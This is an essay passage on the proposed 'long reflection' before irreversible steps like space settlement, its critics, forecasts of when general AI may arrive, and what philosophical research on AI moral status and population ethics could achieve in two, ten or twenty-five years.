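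Waiting for answers does the least harm when the decision is about settling space. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates that each year of delay shrinks what humanity could reach by about one part in five billion. Even a 10,000-year delay would shrink it by only about one part in 500,000. Countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide international approval. They would need to agree early, but they could understand the reason for waiting without first resolving population ethics.

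### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed applying this idea to humanity's future as a whole. In Ord's plan, humanity would first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then spend a long time working out what is valuable, a stage Ord and MacAskill call the long reflection. It would take steps such as settling the galaxy only after that.

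*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews from 2018 in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. He thinks this would be reasonable because humanity may last for billions of years. Ten thousand years out of a billion is proportionally about seven hours of an 80-year life, a short time to spend choosing a career. MacAskill also said it would be reckless to tell an AI system to find out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI supply arguments and leave the judgments to people, at least at first.

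The risk of catastrophe would have to be extremely low for this to work. *What is existential security* points out that even a very low constant risk almost guarantees a catastrophe eventually. At 1% per century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 years without one.

Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the plan can't work in the proposed order. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, but whether to have one is the kind of momentous choice people were supposed to reflect on first. He also thinks the pause would be unstable, because a country that expected a rival to break it and claim the galaxy would have good reason to do so first, and only authoritarian institutions could stop this.

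The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that many small choices about work, family and technology can add up within decades to changes that are too hard to undo, just as a few dramatic decisions can. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more control over people's lives than preventing nuclear war. He also worries that people would get used to a static world, and that a small group could veto ending the reflection.

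Hanson's objection is convincing against a freeze on all lasting change, but Ord's requirement was narrower. He wanted people to be confident in the broad shape of their aims before each bold and possibly irreversible step, and guessed that a minimal set of binding international rules would work better than a world government. A ban on interstellar probes would require countries to monitor launches, not everyone's daily lives. Countries would still have to enforce the ban, and Stocker's worry about a race would still apply.

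The reflection might also reach the wrong conclusions. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that bad reasoning leads to failure in war, trade and practical problems, and that without this pressure ideas could spread because they are fashionable or bring status. This may be right about reasoning in general, but success in war and trade is an unreliable guide to morality, since the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were committed to slavery. Stocker worries that philosophers in a long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. There may also be no single best way to live. MacAskill himself said that if well-informed people still disagreed after all that time, he would be more inclined to doubt that there was a fact of the matter.

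Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that a future run by careful, open-minded people is one in which most disasters have already been avoided. The worst outcomes will probably come from events that get out of control before anyone has finished reflecting, so the prospect of a wise later generation is a poor reason to neglect those outcomes now. This argument applies to postponing philosophy in general.

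Bentham's Bulldog's *For A Deep Reflection* proposes a shorter period of reflection. AI might make more progress in a few years than people could in a thousand, so humanity could reflect "deeply" without stopping for long. A five-year pause would also be much easier to enforce than a 10,000-year one. But the proposal depends on AI being good at philosophy, and it is in tension with MacAskill's wish to leave the judgments to people. However quickly AI wrote about ethics, people would still need years to read its work, argue about it and change their minds.

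### How much time there may be

Estimates of when highly capable AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a target date for an automated AI researcher. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has a list of questions about general AI (July 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

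| Source | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (a target) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | General AI, by a demanding definition | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates are medians and assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80% likely. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, presumably including philosophy, so these two forecasts are the closest to estimates of when AI philosophers might be available. The forecasts may be too late, because the institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating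 progress. OpenAI's date may be too early, since companies have reasons to set ambitious targets.

An automated AI researcher could therefore arrive years before AI that is good at philosophy. In those years, new technology could force decisions faster than before, while people still had to do most of the philosophy themselves. Bostrom's advice to wait works worst in this period.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slowing AI development to gain "an extra year or two". That could roughly double the time left before OpenAI's target date. The extra time would be valuable for testing AI systems and writing rules, but it is very little for philosophy. At the fastest pace of change in the PhilPapers Surveys, a 55–45 split among philosophers would become 56–44 in two years, 62–38 in ten and 72–28 in twenty-five.

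### What research could achieve in that time

**In two years**, a funder would have to rely mostly on people who already work on these subjects, because hiring and training others takes longer. They could work out what follows from each main view about AI's moral status, find policies acceptable on most of those views, and criticise the specifications companies write for their AI systems. They could also prepare precise questions for AI systems to work on later. Some new theoretical results are possible, since the Global Priorities Institute got its main results on tiny probabilities within two and a half years of publishing its agenda. Philosophers almost certainly won't agree on a theory of consciousness or ethics within that time.

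**In ten years**, people who start a doctorate now could finish it and publish for several years. Researchers could complete another round of experiments like the Cogitate project, which took seven years, and perhaps rule out some theories of consciousness. Philosophers could also show that some popular positions on AI's moral status or population ethics are inconsistent, as Arrhenius did with his theorems. Governments would have time to try out laws and correct some of their mistakes, though the gap between a moral argument and a change in the law has often been much longer.

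**In twenty-five years**, many of today's philosophers would retire and younger ones with different views would replace them. Specialists might broadly agree on some questions that are new today, such as how to count the interests of identical copies. Agreement on the oldest questions would still be unlikely; Koch lost his twenty-five-year bet about consciousness.

The two-year projects are worth doing on any of these forecasts, because people will need provisional answers whether general AI comes in 2032 or 2050. Bostrom's argument counts most against work that produces results only after twenty-five years, since AI may get the same results sooner. Such work would matter a lot, however, if AI came late or stayed bad at philosophy.

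Training people is worthwhile even if AI comes fairly soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if humans stay in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and they may not be able to learn fast enough once change speeds up. Someone who starts studying population ethics today may never solve it, but could be one of the few people able to notice when an AI system's solution is wrong.
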